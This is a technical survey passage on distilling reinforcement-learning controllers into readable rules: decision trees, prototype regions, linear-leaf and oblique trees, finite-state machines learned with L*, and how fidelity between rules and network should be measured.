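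Harder tasks needed trees with more tests. The tree extracted for landing a simulated spacecraft had 26. With only its top four tests, the tree landed the craft in 51% of runs. After the program adjusted the weights in those four tests to increase the return, the tree succeeded in 96% of runs, compared with 94% for the network. The adjusted tree is a good controller, but the adjustment isn't designed to preserve agreement with the network.

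### Regions around prototype states

Deproost and colleagues use a list of prototype states instead of tests as their rule model. Each prototype has its own linear formula, and the controller uses the formula of the prototype closest to the current state. The boundary between two prototypes is flat and lies halfway between them. In the diagonal example, prototypes at (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) reproduce the network exactly.

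The program starts with one formula fitted to 100 recorded runs of the network. In each round, it takes the states that are far from their prototype and uses the network's critic, the part that estimates Q, to estimate the value of the action the current formula gives. It clusters the states with the lowest values, puts new prototypes at the cluster centres, and refits the formulas.

This measure is imperfect because a lander about to crash has a low value whatever it does. The program may therefore add prototypes for that situation even if the formula already matches the network. Subtracting the value of the formula's action from the value of the network's action, as in Bastani and colleagues' analysis, would avoid this.

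The table compares the method with a version that places new prototypes at random, averaged over 20 runs.

| Task | Network's return | Return, critic | Return, random | Formulas, critic | Formulas, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple navigation | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Car in a valley | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Spacecraft landing | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
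| Two-legged walker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic saves many formulas without losing much return, although neither version walks nearly as well as the network.

One run on the car task produced only three formulas. The middle one sets the force to −1.846x + 39.945v − 1.567, where x is the car's position and v its velocity. At x = −0.573, near the bottom of the valley, a stationary car gets a force of −0.51, which pushes it left. The force there points right once the car is moving right faster than about 0.013. So the formula backs the car up the left slope and then helps it accelerate down again. The other two formulas push the car to the right near the top of the left slope and all the way up the right slope.

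This description of the strategy is clear partly because the task has only two inputs. The walker has 24, and it is hard to picture which of 117 prototypes is closest to a state in 24 dimensions. Which prototype is closest also depends on the units of the inputs. The car's velocity never exceeds 0.07 while its position varies by 1.8, so velocity has almost no effect on the distance. This is probably why the three regions lie side by side along the position axis. Deproost and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between regions may be too complex to give any insight.

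### Copying a continuous action

When a network outputs a force, the simplest approach is to sort the forces into bins, as with the five-sensor robot's wheel speeds. However, the number of bins is hard to choose, and an ordinary classifier treats a neighbouring bin and the opposite extreme as equally wrong. The number of bin combinations also grows quickly with the number of outputs. Five outputs with eight bins each give 32,768 combinations, so each output needs its own tree.

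A regression tree avoids both problems by predicting the number itself. Each leaf holds a constant, the average of the network's outputs for the examples there, and the learner picks tests that reduce the squared error. But the average can be a bad output. If the network steers hard left to pass a pillar on one side and hard right to pass it on the other, a leaf that contains both cases can output a steering command that leads straight into the pillar.

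The other problem is that constant leaves make the output jump. Suppose the network's force is 30 times the pole's angle, rising from −3 at −0.1 radians to 3 at 0.1. A tree that divides this range into eight equal leaves can only output ±0.375, ±1.125, ±1.875 and ±2.625. The force jumps by 0.75 at each threshold and is never zero. If the pole leans by 0.001 radians, the network pushes with a force of 0.03 and the tree with 0.375. When the pole swings past vertical, the tree pushes it back just as hard, and this repeats indefinitely.

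More leaves make the jumps smaller, but slowly. With m constant leaves, the average error is 1/(4m) of the full range of forces, as in the diagonal example, so an average error of 1% again takes 25 leaves per input. A single linear leaf is exact when the network's response is a line. If the response is a smooth curve, doubling the number of leaves roughly halves the error with constant leaves and quarters it with linear ones.

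With linear leaves, the output can still jump at the border between two leaves, because their formulas don't have to agree there. A formula fitted to a narrow range of states can also give absurd values outside that range, whereas a leaf that outputs an average always stays within the range of the network's own outputs.

### A tree that balances the pole but shakes it

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) fitted a regression tree with constant leaves, up to seven tests deep, to data from a teacher network that balanced a pole. The teacher had learned using TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions, and could apply any force from −3 to 3. They added random noise to its actions while it ran so that the data would include recoveries.

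They also gave the tree an extra input, the pole's angle plus a fixed multiple of its angular velocity. A threshold on this input is a diagonal split on angle and angular velocity, so the tree can use the most useful oblique test without searching for it. This works well when an engineer knows in advance which combination matters.

The tree kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 test runs, so its return was as high as the network's. But the tree rapidly switched the direction of the force, while the network applied small, smooth corrections. The return doesn't reflect this difference because it only counts the steps the pole stays up. Al-Tamari and Kadour warn that such switching could cause severe wear on a real machine.

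It's hard to tell how far the pole swung. The paper reports swings of about 0.5 radians either way but also says they stay within the failure limit of 0.209 radians, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

Al-Tamari and Kadour suggest smoothing the tree's output with a filter. This would probably reduce the switching, but the force would depend on earlier outputs as well as the current readings, so the controller would no longer be reactive. The filter's delay might also make the pole harder to balance.

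A tree copied from a network can behave more smoothly than the network itself. Dhebar and colleagues tested a simulated arm with five links whose motor could turn one way, turn the other way or do nothing. The tree chose actions in a regular pattern and completed the task more often than the network, whose choices were erratic. In this case, the smoother behaviour made the tree a better controller, even though it was also an error in copying the network.

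### Linear leaves for a docking ship

Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas (2022), in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees*, tried linear leaves on a task with more outputs. Their network docks a simulated ship from up to 400 metres away, using nine inputs such as the distance to the berth and the ship's velocity. It sets five values: the force and direction of each of two rotating thrusters, and the force of a third thruster that pushes sideways.

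A single tree covered all five outputs, with five linear formulas in each leaf. A follow-up, *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (2022), explains that using one tree requires putting the outputs on the same scale so that the program can average their errors, but that growing five separate trees would take much longer. The first training set came from random states. The program then used the tree to steer the ship and added examples from the runs that failed.

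The tree had 681 leaves, each reached after 5 to 15 tests. The leaves contained 3,405 formulas with up to 10 numbers each, or at most about 34,000 in total, compared with about 166,000 in the network. Gjærum and colleagues accept that nobody could work through the whole tree, but a person can follow the path to one leaf and read its formulas.

Over 1,000 runs, the average errors were 14 to 16 kilonewtons for the rotating thrusters' forces, 14 to 17 degrees for their directions, and 9 kilonewtons for the sideways force. All were between 7% and 10% of the full range. The errors were largest far from the harbour, where the tree's outputs followed the network's but were noisy.

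These errors matter because the tree was meant to explain the network's actions while the network steered the ship. Each explanation lists how much each input contributed to the result of the leaf's formula. If the formula gives a thruster direction 17 degrees away from the network's, the explanation is for an action the ship didn't take.

### ORCAID: oblique tests and linear leaves together

*ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) combines oblique tests with linear leaves for networks with continuous actions. The program first runs the network and clusters the visited states, so that those visited very often don't dominate. It then creates new states by adding a little noise to the cluster centres, and queries the network in each.

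To find a test, the method combines the inputs into fewer features and draws many random flat boundaries, each through a few of the examples. For each boundary, it fits a linear formula to the examples on each side and measures the remaining error. An evolutionary search then improves the best boundary. Liu and colleagues' method instead chooses tests that make the Q-values on each side as similar as possible, even if one linear formula would fit them all.

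Once the tree is complete, the program deletes inputs that barely affect a formula and merges neighbouring regions if one formula fits both nearly as well. It repeats the process with DAgger, keeping only the new states where the tree's action was far from the network's. On a version of the valley task, this produced two rules that performed as well as the network.

The researchers compared ORCAID with plain regression trees and with Cubist, a descendant of M5 that uses axis-aligned tests and linear formulas. The table shows five of the nine tasks. Return is given as a percentage of the network's return, and size is the researchers' count of the numbers and conditions in the model.

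| Task | Plain tree: return | Size | Cubist: return | Size | ORCAID: return | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum | 5 | 4,147 | 69 | 1,595 | 103 | 146 |
| Spacecraft landing | 39 | 4,099 | 88 | 1,161 | 90 | 316 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 2,384 | 101 | 2,761 | 90 | 62 |
| One-legged hopper | 17 | 4,238 | 86 | 850 | 89 | 720 |
| Half-cheetah | 47 | 6,032 | 85 | 7,500 | 78 | 3,215 |

Most of the improvement in return comes from the linear formulas, since Cubist also has them and does almost as well as ORCAID or better on every task here except the double pendulum. The oblique tests mainly make the models smaller. Removing the linear formulas from ORCAID had a smaller effect on the swimmer, lowering the return from 90% to 83% with trees two tests deep.

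The sizes exaggerate the difference between ORCAID's models and plain trees. A plain tree's size is the sum, over all its leaves, of the number of inputs plus the leaf's depth. A tree with a single test on the four-input pole task therefore has a size of 10, although it contains only one threshold and two forces. This formula implies that the swimmer's plain tree has roughly 130 leaves, which is still much more to read than ORCAID's model, but not 38 times as much.

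Sometimes even ORCAID is more than the task needs. For balancing a single pole with a continuous force, Cubist matched the network's return with one rule, which is a linear formula. With four rules, it copied the network's forces more accurately but averaged 82% of its return, though the results varied a lot between runs. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree used up to 128 constant leaves for the same task, and a single formula would have avoided the jumps between leaves.

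A small oblique model can still be hard to interpret. One ORCAID model for the swimmer, a chain of three links that moves through fluid, has a single test, which checks whether a weighted sum of five readings exceeds 0.4. The researchers conclude from the two largest weights, 0.7 for the angle of the second joint and −0.6 for a sideways velocity, that the test separates the power stroke from the recovery stroke. But the other three readings have weights of 0.2 each, so together they can also push the sum over the threshold. To check the interpretation, one would have to look at which states fall on each side.

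## Sensors, derived features and memory

Extracted rules can use only the inputs that the tree learner receives. ORCAID's rule for the swimmer uses joint angles because the simulator supplies them. If it supplied only camera images, the rule would have to use pixels. If the network's action depended on something that happened ten seconds earlier, no rule based only on the current readings could describe that dependence.

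### From pixels to named objects

An Atari screen, shrunk and converted to grey, typically has 80 × 80 = 6,400 pixels. A tree for Pong could test whether pixel 3,217 is brighter than 0.4, but the test would mean nothing to a reader and be of little use for choosing a move, because the ball lights up different pixels whenever it moves. A single frame also doesn't show which way the ball is going.

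Researchers therefore extract the objects first and give the tree learner a short list of numbers. The Pong network that Bastani and colleagues copied played from images, but their tree did not. It received the ball's horizontal and vertical position and velocity, and the position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) of the player's paddle. The paper calls this a seven-dimensional state, although it lists eight quantities.

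An extracted tree can use numbers such as the ball's position even when the network takes images as input, because the game provides both for every moment. The program shows the network an image and stores the network's action with the numbers extracted from that image. Querying the network on invented states is harder with images. TREPAN could generate a set of sensor readings and feed it straight to the network, but a program that generates a ball position also has to draw the matching screen. DAgger and VIPER avoid this problem because all the states they query come from a running game.

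Bastani and colleagues consider this kind of input reasonable for safety-critical systems, and point out that most proofs need a model of the system in the same terms anyway. That is a good argument if the tree will replace the network, but a weaker one if the tree is meant to explain the network, which never received those inputs.

The OCAtari framework supplies object lists for Atari games, and *HackAtari* (2024) builds on it to train and compare deep networks and more readable controllers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns extracted trees into short Python programs that people can edit.

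### What the list leaves out

Translating the input into objects can hide what the network responds to. In an experiment reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), researchers added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame. The brightness of these pixels showed which action a strong expert program would take. The researchers trained some networks to predict the expert's action from these frames, and trained control networks on frames with random hints. All the networks scored at least as well as human players, and the researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play.

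Suppose someone extracts a tree from one of the networks that used the hints, and the tree's inputs are the positions of the ball and paddle. The expert moves its paddle to meet the ball, and the network copies the expert, so the tree will probably have sensible rules about meeting the ball. It may agree with the network almost all the time and play well. But its rules describe the expert's strategy, while the network reads the answer off the top of the screen. If the hints were removed, the network would probably fail and the tree would play as before.

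Real games contain similar cues. *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that a network could learn to play Sonic the Hedgehog reasonably well from the scoreboard and timer alone. Few people would think to include either in a list of objects.

A longer list doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The Pong list above leaves out the opponent's paddle, which some trained networks follow instead of the ball, as *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports. Adding it would let the tree describe such a network. But the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so the two positions are strongly correlated, and *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025) points out that listing objects does not break this correlation. The tree learner will use whichever position separates the recorded actions slightly better, and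 that difference may be due to chance in the sample.

A better black-box check is to change the image while keeping the listed numbers the same, such as by covering the scoreboard. If the network's action changes, it depends on something that the tree can't express. Hiding the opponent or changing how it moves can show whether the network follows the ball or the opponent. *HackAtari* provides 50 such variations of 16 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested controllers on variations like these. Those trained with object lists performed better under visual changes than those trained on pixels, but some still relied on shortcuts that failed when the game's dynamics changed.

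### Bratko's two trees for one pole balancer

Even when the inputs contain everything relevant, they may be in the wrong form. Bratko (1997) showed this in *Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill*, with a person instead of a network as the controller.

Eight students learned to control a simulated pole and cart by pushing left or right with a force of 10 newtons. They had to bring the cart to the middle of the track and keep it there for two seconds. They saw only four bars on a screen, labelled A to D, and did not know what they were controlling. Two students who had succeeded at least once then tried to write their skill as a program. After about a week, none of their programs, typically about 30 lines long, could do the task. Control theory provides a one-line solution, which is to push in the direction given by the sign of a weighted sum of the four variables.

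One of the two students, Andrej Zalar, then recorded two careful demonstrations of ten seconds each, this time with an animated picture of the pole. He used the program RETIS to fit regression trees with linear formulas in the leaves. The tree that Bratko prints has only two tests, both on the cart's position, and three formulas. The sign of the result from the formula in the leaf reached sets the direction of the push.

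This tree did the task well, but it reversed the force about five times as often as Zalar did, almost as often as the simulator allowed. He typically kept pushing in one direction for five to eight time steps. The tree's behaviour looked more like that of the one-line formula from control theory, probably because both controllers reverse the force whenever a weighted sum crosses zero. Once the sum is near zero, each push carries it across and triggers another reversal.

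Bratko suspected that the inputs were the problem. People notice which way the pole leans and which way it is turning, but they can't see its angular velocity to three decimal places, and they don't compute a weighted sum before each push. The students had also complained that their programs could use only the current values, while they themselves had paid attention to how long a variable had been moving in one direction.

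For the second tree, Bratko therefore replaced every number with its sign (positive, zero or negative) and added the direction of the previous push. He also removed the moments when none of these had changed, which left 400 of the 999 examples. The resulting tree is shown here in words. Its last column gives the number of examples in which the person did what the leaf predicts.

```
last push was left:
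|  pole turning left or still: push left              85 of 85
|  pole turning right:
|  |  pole upright or leaning left: push left         62 of 97
|  |  pole leaning right: push right                   9 of 12
last push was right:
|  pole turning right or still: push right           105 of 106
|  pole turning left:
|  |  pole upright or leaning right: see below
```

The last branch mirrors the one for a left push, except that it treats an exactly upright pole slightly differently. If the pole leans right, the person kept pushing right in 42 of 62 examples. If it is upright or leans left, he switched to the left in 24 of 38.

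The strategy is to push in one direction for as long as the pole is turning that way. When the pole starts to swing back, the controller keeps pushing in the same direction until the pole is upright or nearly so, and then reverses.

The tree doesn't specify exactly when to reverse, as its mixed leaves show. It also doesn't use the cart's position or velocity, even though the task was to centre the cart. In simulator experiments, reversing earlier on one side than on the other made the pole's swings lopsided and the cart drift. Bratko found that one setting matched the person's recordings well. With this setting, the controller reverses at 40% of the pole's furthest lean when the pole swings back from the right (at 2 degrees after a lean of 5 degrees, for example), but waits until the pole is upright when it swings back from the left. This moves the cart to the right, and the opposite setting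 moves it to the left.

With these switch points and a few more rules about when to move the cart, the controller's behaviour looked very similar to the person's. The controller was far from optimal, but it coped well with different starting positions, poles and carts. However, the switch points came from experiments and from comparing graphs by eye, so the tree alone accounts for only part of the similarity.

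An agreement score would not have shown the benefit of the second tree. The tree matches the person in 327 of the 400 examples, but always repeating the last push would match in 311. A controller that did this would soon drop the pole because it would never reverse. In general, a tree that takes the previous action as an input can score highly without learning when to change, because the previous action predicts the next one so well.

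The inputs that suited Zalar may not suit a network. A reactive network receives exact numbers and has no record of its last push, so a tree based on signs and the previous push would describe it badly. Researchers also know which inputs a network receives, while Bratko had to infer them from what operators said. But a tree extracted from a network can fail in the same way as the first tree. Al-Tamari and Kadour's tree balanced the pole but shook it. Counting how often each controller reverses the force would reveal the difference in this case too.

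### Identical readings, different turns

Ledezma and colleagues warned in 2001 that their method works only for reactive controllers. They wrote that the models would be "quite inaccurate" if the action also depended on something like memory.

In one example, a robot enters a corridor and passes a lamp, which is on the left wall in half of the runs and on the right in the other half. It drives forward for 18 more steps and reaches a junction, where it has to turn towards the side the lamp was on. By then the lamp is out of range, and the sensors give the same readings in both cases.

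A recurrent network can solve this task because it can store the lamp's position in its hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step and uses to choose its actions. A tree that receives only the current readings has to choose the same turn every time, so it can match the network's choice at the junction in at most 50% of cases, however many leaves it has or examples it is trained on.

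Overall agreement would still be high. A run has 20 steps, and on 19 of them both controllers drive forward. If the tree gets half of the turns right, its fidelity is 19.5/20 = 97.5%, but it fails the task in half of the runs.

If a tree copies a network badly, it is worth checking whether the network uses memory before growing a bigger tree. One sign of memory is nearly identical readings in the log that led to different actions. If the network can be queried, a more direct test is to give it two different histories that end in the same reading and see whether its action changes.

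### Giving the rules a memory

The simplest remedy is to add past readings to the tree's inputs. In the corridor, these must go back 19 steps to include the lamp. With eight sensors, the tree then has 160 inputs, most of them irrelevant, and it fails again if the corridor is one step longer. Den Boef's wall-following rules included only two past sets of readings, but extraction still failed for both networks that used past readings.

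Adding the previous action takes only one extra input. It helped with Bratko's pole balancer, but it is useless in the corridor, where the previous action is always "forward". A derived feature such as "side of the last lamp" would solve the problem with a single test. But to define that feature, an engineer has to know in advance what the network remembers, which may be what the extraction is meant to uncover.

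A finite-state machine is a more general solution. It has a fixed number of memory states, and each new reading determines both the action and the next state. Three states are enough for the corridor, whatever its length. The machine starts in a neutral state, moves to "left" or "right" when it passes the lamp, and stays in that state until the junction, where the state determines the turn.

### Learning a state machine from queries

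The standard algorithm for learning such a machine from queries is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. Each query is now a sequence of readings instead of a single set of readings. The program resets the network's memory, feeds the sequence to the network, and records the network's last action.

L* decides which histories need separate states by trying out continuations:

| History | Action if the junction comes next |
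|---|---|
| Lamp on the left | turn left |
| Lamp on the left, then corridor | turn left |
| Lamp on the right | turn right |

The first two histories can share a state as long as no continuation leads the network to give different outputs for them. The third needs a separate state. When the table is complete, L* proposes a machine, which must then be checked for equivalence with the network. If the two aren't equivalent, L* needs a counterexample, a sequence for which they give different outputs. It uses this to find a new continuation, splits a state, and repeats the process.

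A network can't answer the question about equivalence. Comparing it with the L* machine on random sequences would keep the whole method black-box, but could easily miss rare differences. In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) use the hidden states instead. Their program divides the space of hidden states into a few regions and treats each region as a state, which gives it a second, rough machine. It then looks for sequences on which the two machines disagree, and runs the network to find out which one is wrong. If the L* machine is wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. Otherwise, the program splits a region and continues. Only the L* queries are black-box, since the search for counterexamples uses the hidden states.

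Weiss and colleagues tested this on networks that accept or reject strings of symbols, not on controllers. For each of seven standard small languages, it recovered the correct machine in under two seconds. A harder test used strings with balanced parentheses, such as "(a(b))". No finite-state machine can handle unlimited nesting, so the test measured how many levels the extracted machine could handle. With the hidden states, it reached a depth of 8 for both networks tested, compared with only 2 and 3 with random sequences.

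The counterexamples found during extraction can be more useful than the extracted machine. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training strings or 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the extraction program found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The extraction as a whole still failed, because the last machine had 134 states and its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. But the network really does accept "25.net", since the program checks every counterexample by running the network.

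L* still has two problems with controllers. It needs a finite set of possible inputs, while most sensors give continuous readings. It also tests the network on input sequences that may never occur, such as a junction before any lamp, and can add states that only describe the network's arbitrary responses to them. TREPAN has a similar problem with impossible combinations of sensor readings at a single moment.

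### Making the network's own memory discrete

The method in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) requires access to the controller's internals, so it is not black-box. They inserted two small networks into a trained controller, one where it processes the screen and one where it passes on its hidden state. Each network encoded its input in units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, then approximately reconstructed the input from them. After further training to match the original controller's action probabilities, the modified controller had a finite number of memory states and observations. They then ran it, recorded every transition, and merged equivalent states.

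The method recovered the smallest correct machine in 11 of 12 test cases with known answers. On Atari games, the machines were surprisingly small. One for Pong had 3 states and 10 observations, and matched the network's perfect score of 21. Each observation led to the same action in every state, so the machine needed no memory. The machines for Bowling and Freeway had only one observation each, so they played a fixed sequence of moves regardless of what was on the screen.

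In two games, the machines scored much lower than the networks. In Breakout, the network scored 773 and the machines scored 377 to 423. After clearing the first board, the player has to press the fire button to continue, and the machine never did. This situation arises so rarely that the extra networks had not learned to preserve the information about it.

In a follow-up, *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) cast doubt on how much the small machines explain. They found that merging equivalent states groups situations that look completely different to a person. They examined the unmerged machines instead, looking for branches, which are points where the next state depended on the screen. One Pong machine branched once per round, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds.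 They then removed branches one at a time and checked the score. In all seven Atari games they tested, they could remove every branch without lowering the score.

Two analyses of Pong produced machines that both score 21, although one needs only the screen and the other needs only memory. This is possible because the games were deterministic and every run was the same, so the time elapsed and the contents of the screen can each be worked out from the other. Recordings of identical runs can't show which of the two a network uses, so one has to vary the game to find out. When Danesh and colleagues tried games with randomness, the machines were often too large to analyse.

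They had more success with pole balancing from random starting positions. The pruned machine had four states and mostly switched between one that pushed left and one that pushed right. It left the "push left" state when the pole's angular velocity rose above a threshold. Its form resembles that of Bratko's second tree, which also begins with the direction of the last push.

### Recent work on controllers with memory

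The most relevant recent method is fully black-box. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) record sequences of observations and actions from a recurrent network and build a state machine from them in one of two ways. The first uses an older algorithm, Alergia, which arranges all the recorded histories in a tree and merges those that lead to statistically similar behaviour. The second, their own method, trains another network to imitate the original, but limits its memory to a fixed number of values. They then extract the state machine from this new network, which requires looking inside it but not inside the original.

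The table shows the average return for five of their seven single-model tasks. Higher is better, and the number of memory states is in brackets.

| Task | Network | Alergia | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 8.86 | 8.52 (20) | 8.54 (3) |
| Rock sampling | −48.17 | −51.49 (6) | −48.70 (3) |
| Data network | −12.56 | −13.76 (11) | −12.71 (3) |
| Evading a pursuer | 0.85 | 0.85 (4) | 0.84 (3) |
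| Drone | 0.61 | 0.58 (5) | 0.58 (3) |

Three memory states were enough to keep most of the return. The loss was larger when one controller had to work in many versions of a task, because it also had to store clues about which version it was in. In one such task, Hudák and colleagues removed the limit on the second network's memory. The network then performed as well as the original, so the loss came from the memory limit rather than from the training method.

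Other work addresses the need for a finite set of inputs. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extracts machines from networks with very large or infinite input sets. *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies* (2026) clusters observations into a limited number of symbols, then applies an algorithm like L* to recorded robot trajectories. In a small grid example, the method learned separate states for two routes that split at one square and a shared state where they met again.

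A machine with three memory states can still be hard to read, because it needs an entry for each combination of memory state and observation. The task of evading a pursuer has about 158,000 observations, so three states could require 474,000 entries. Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) deal with this in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* by using a state machine for the memory and decision trees for the behaviour within each part of the strategy. They convert existing state machines, so the method could also be applied to ones extracted from networks. In the corridor, the tree for the "left" state would need just one test: if there is a wall directly ahead, turn left; otherwise, drive forward.

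## Measuring how closely the rules match the network

Fidelity is the share of test states in which the rule model and the teacher network choose the same action. For n test states s₁ to sₙ,

fidelity = (1/n) × Σ 1[T(sᵢ) = N(sᵢ)]

where T(s) is the tree's action, N(s) is the network's, and 1[...] is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Researchers still use this formula unchanged. For example, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) applies it to 20,000 held-out examples from a team of controllers.

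The formula doesn't specify where the test states come from, and the result depends heavily on that. For example, if a tree matches its network in every state where the robot is on course but in only half of the states where it is off course, its score will be higher when more of the test states are on course.

| Test states | Share off course | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Visited by the network | 1% | 99.5% |
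| Visited by the tree | 40% | 80% |
| Drawn at random from the sensors' ranges | 90% | 55% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The first measures how well the tree summarises what the network normally does. The second measures how often the tree agrees with the network when the tree is in control. The third gives weight to unusual conditions, such as a broken sensor, but many of the random states may be impossible.

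Engelhardt, Oedingen and colleagues compared similar sources of training data in *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023). They fitted oblique decision trees up to ten tests deep to networks for seven control tasks. The table shows the smallest depth that solved four of these tasks.

| Task | Network's states | Random states | Network's and trees' states |
|---|---|---|---|
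| Swinging up a two-link arm | 1 | more than 10 | 1 |
| Spacecraft landing | more than 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Swinging up a pendulum | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | more than 10 | more than 10 | 7 |

A good network swings the pendulum up quickly and then holds it there, so its log consists mostly of nearly identical upright states. Random states, by contrast, include regions the network never visits. On the task of driving a car out of a valley, the network had learned arbitrary actions for those regions, and trees trained on random states copied them. Test sets drawn from either source have the same biases, so fidelity on the pendulum log would mostly measure whether the tree can hold an upright pendulum still.

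### How far 99% agreement goes

Suppose a tree matches the network in 99% of states, and disagreements are independent from one step to the next. The probability that they agree at every step of a 200-step run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. For them to agree throughout 95% of such runs, the tree would have to match the network in about 99.97% of states.

Real disagreements tend to cluster, because successive states are similar. If they came in bursts of ten steps, a tree with 99% fidelity would have 0.2 bursts per run on average, and about 82% of runs would have none. Fidelity is the same whether or not disagreements cluster, so the share of runs without any disagreement is also worth reporting. If the 99% was measured on states the network visited, it may not hold after the tree's first mistake, because errors compound.

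Rules can match the network in every test and still sometimes disagree with it. If the true disagreement rate is p, the probability of seeing no disagreements in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So after n tests without a disagreement, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tests, that limit is 0.3%, and at that rate about 45% of 200-step runs would contain a disagreement.

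Consecutive log entries are not independent tests, so counting runs is safer than counting steps. If a tree matches the network throughout 59 separate runs of 200 steps, treating all 11,800 steps as independent would give an upper limit of 0.025% on the share of steps where the two disagree. Counting runs gives an upper limit of about 5% on the share of runs with any disagreement, and this limit holds even if disagreements come in bursts.

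### Common actions and easy states

Fidelity can also be high because the network nearly always does the same thing. Suppose a network brakes in 50 of 1,000 test states, and a tree brakes in 30 of those states and in 10 others. The tree misses 20 braking states and adds 10, so it disagrees with the network in 30 states and its fidelity is 97%. A rule that never brakes would still have a fidelity of 95%.

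The majority baseline is the score of a copy that always chooses the network's most common action. Here the tree corrects 2 of the baseline's 5 percentage points of error, or 40%. Scores for each action also help. The tree brakes in 30 of the 50 cases where the network brakes, so its recall for braking is 60%. The network also brakes in 30 of the 40 cases where the tree does, so the tree's precision is 75%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67. The majority baseline never brakes, so its F1 score for braking is 0.

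*DeforestVis* (2023) warns that plain accuracy can be a poor measure of fidelity when the data are unbalanced or some mistakes are more serious than others. *AI/ML for Network Security* (Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues, 2022) uses F1 to compare trees with classifiers of network traffic. F1 corrects for unbalanced data but doesn't weight mistakes by how serious they are, so it treats a missed emergency stop the same as an unnecessary tap on the brakes.

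For continuous actions, researchers usually report the mean squared error or R², which is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the network's outputs. Unlike the squared error, R² has a built-in baseline, because a copy that always outputs the network's average action scores 0. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reports a mean squared error of 0.56 for a tree that copies a pendulum controller, and 1.66 for a CART tree. The better tree's typical error is √0.56 ≈ 0.75, which is 19% of the torque range in the usual version of this task (−2 to 2). Its R² would be 0.81 if the network's torques had a variance of 3, but only 0.07, barely better than a constant torque, if the variance were 0.6.

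### A tree that runs a power grid

A study of a simulated power grid shows how much these details matter. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a network to prevent overloads in a grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. The network chooses among 219 actions, which reroute power by changing the grid's connections. They copied the network with a decision tree of 100 leaves and with a random forest, which combines the predictions of many trees, in this case 100 trees with about 190,000 nodes in total.

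They recorded only states in which at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so long calm periods don't dominate the score. The controllers then ran the grid in 100 new episodes of up to 6,048 steps, or three weeks of simulated time.

| | Tree | Forest | Network | No action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the network's first choice | 78.3% | 63.3% | | |
| Has the network's first choice in its top three | 99.9% | 93.8% | | |
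| Average steps survived | 4,728 | 4,728 | 3,884 | 1,584 |
| Episodes completed | 59 | 59 | 37 | 3 |

A tree can rank actions by how common they were among the training examples in a leaf. In 21.6% of test states, the network's first choice was second or third in the tree's ranking. The tree would act differently from the network in these states, because a controller carries out only its first choice. The 99.9% top-three agreement would be reassuring if the network rated its top few actions almost equally, but the agreement scores don't show whether it did.

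The high score may also just reflect how few actions the network uses regularly. Two of the 219 actions were far more common than the rest, so a fixed ranking with those two at the top might score highly too.

Dmitruka and Freivalds don't report a majority baseline, but their figures imply a rough lower limit for it. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always predicts the same action, a change at substation 8. If the test states are distributed in the same way, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 of the 78.3 percentage points of agreement. At least 67.9 points then come from states where the network's first choice was that action. A copy that always chose it would therefore match the network at least 67.9% of the time, more often than the forest does.

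Surprisingly, the forest copied the network less well than one small tree, probably because the training labels were noisy. For each state, the researchers drew three actions at random according to the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with conflicting labels. They suggest that the forest averaged over these labels while the tree predicted the dominant action. Training both models on the network's most probable action for each state would test this.

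The difference of 15 percentage points in fidelity had almost no effect in the closed loop, where the tree survived 472,802 steps in total and the forest 472,804. Perhaps both chose the same common action whenever the choice mattered. Running a controller that always takes that action would have been a useful check.

Both copies also outlasted the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds point out that the network was not fully trained and chose its actions partly at random, while the copies always take their first choice. If the network also always took its first choice, the comparison would show how much of the improvement comes from removing the randomness.

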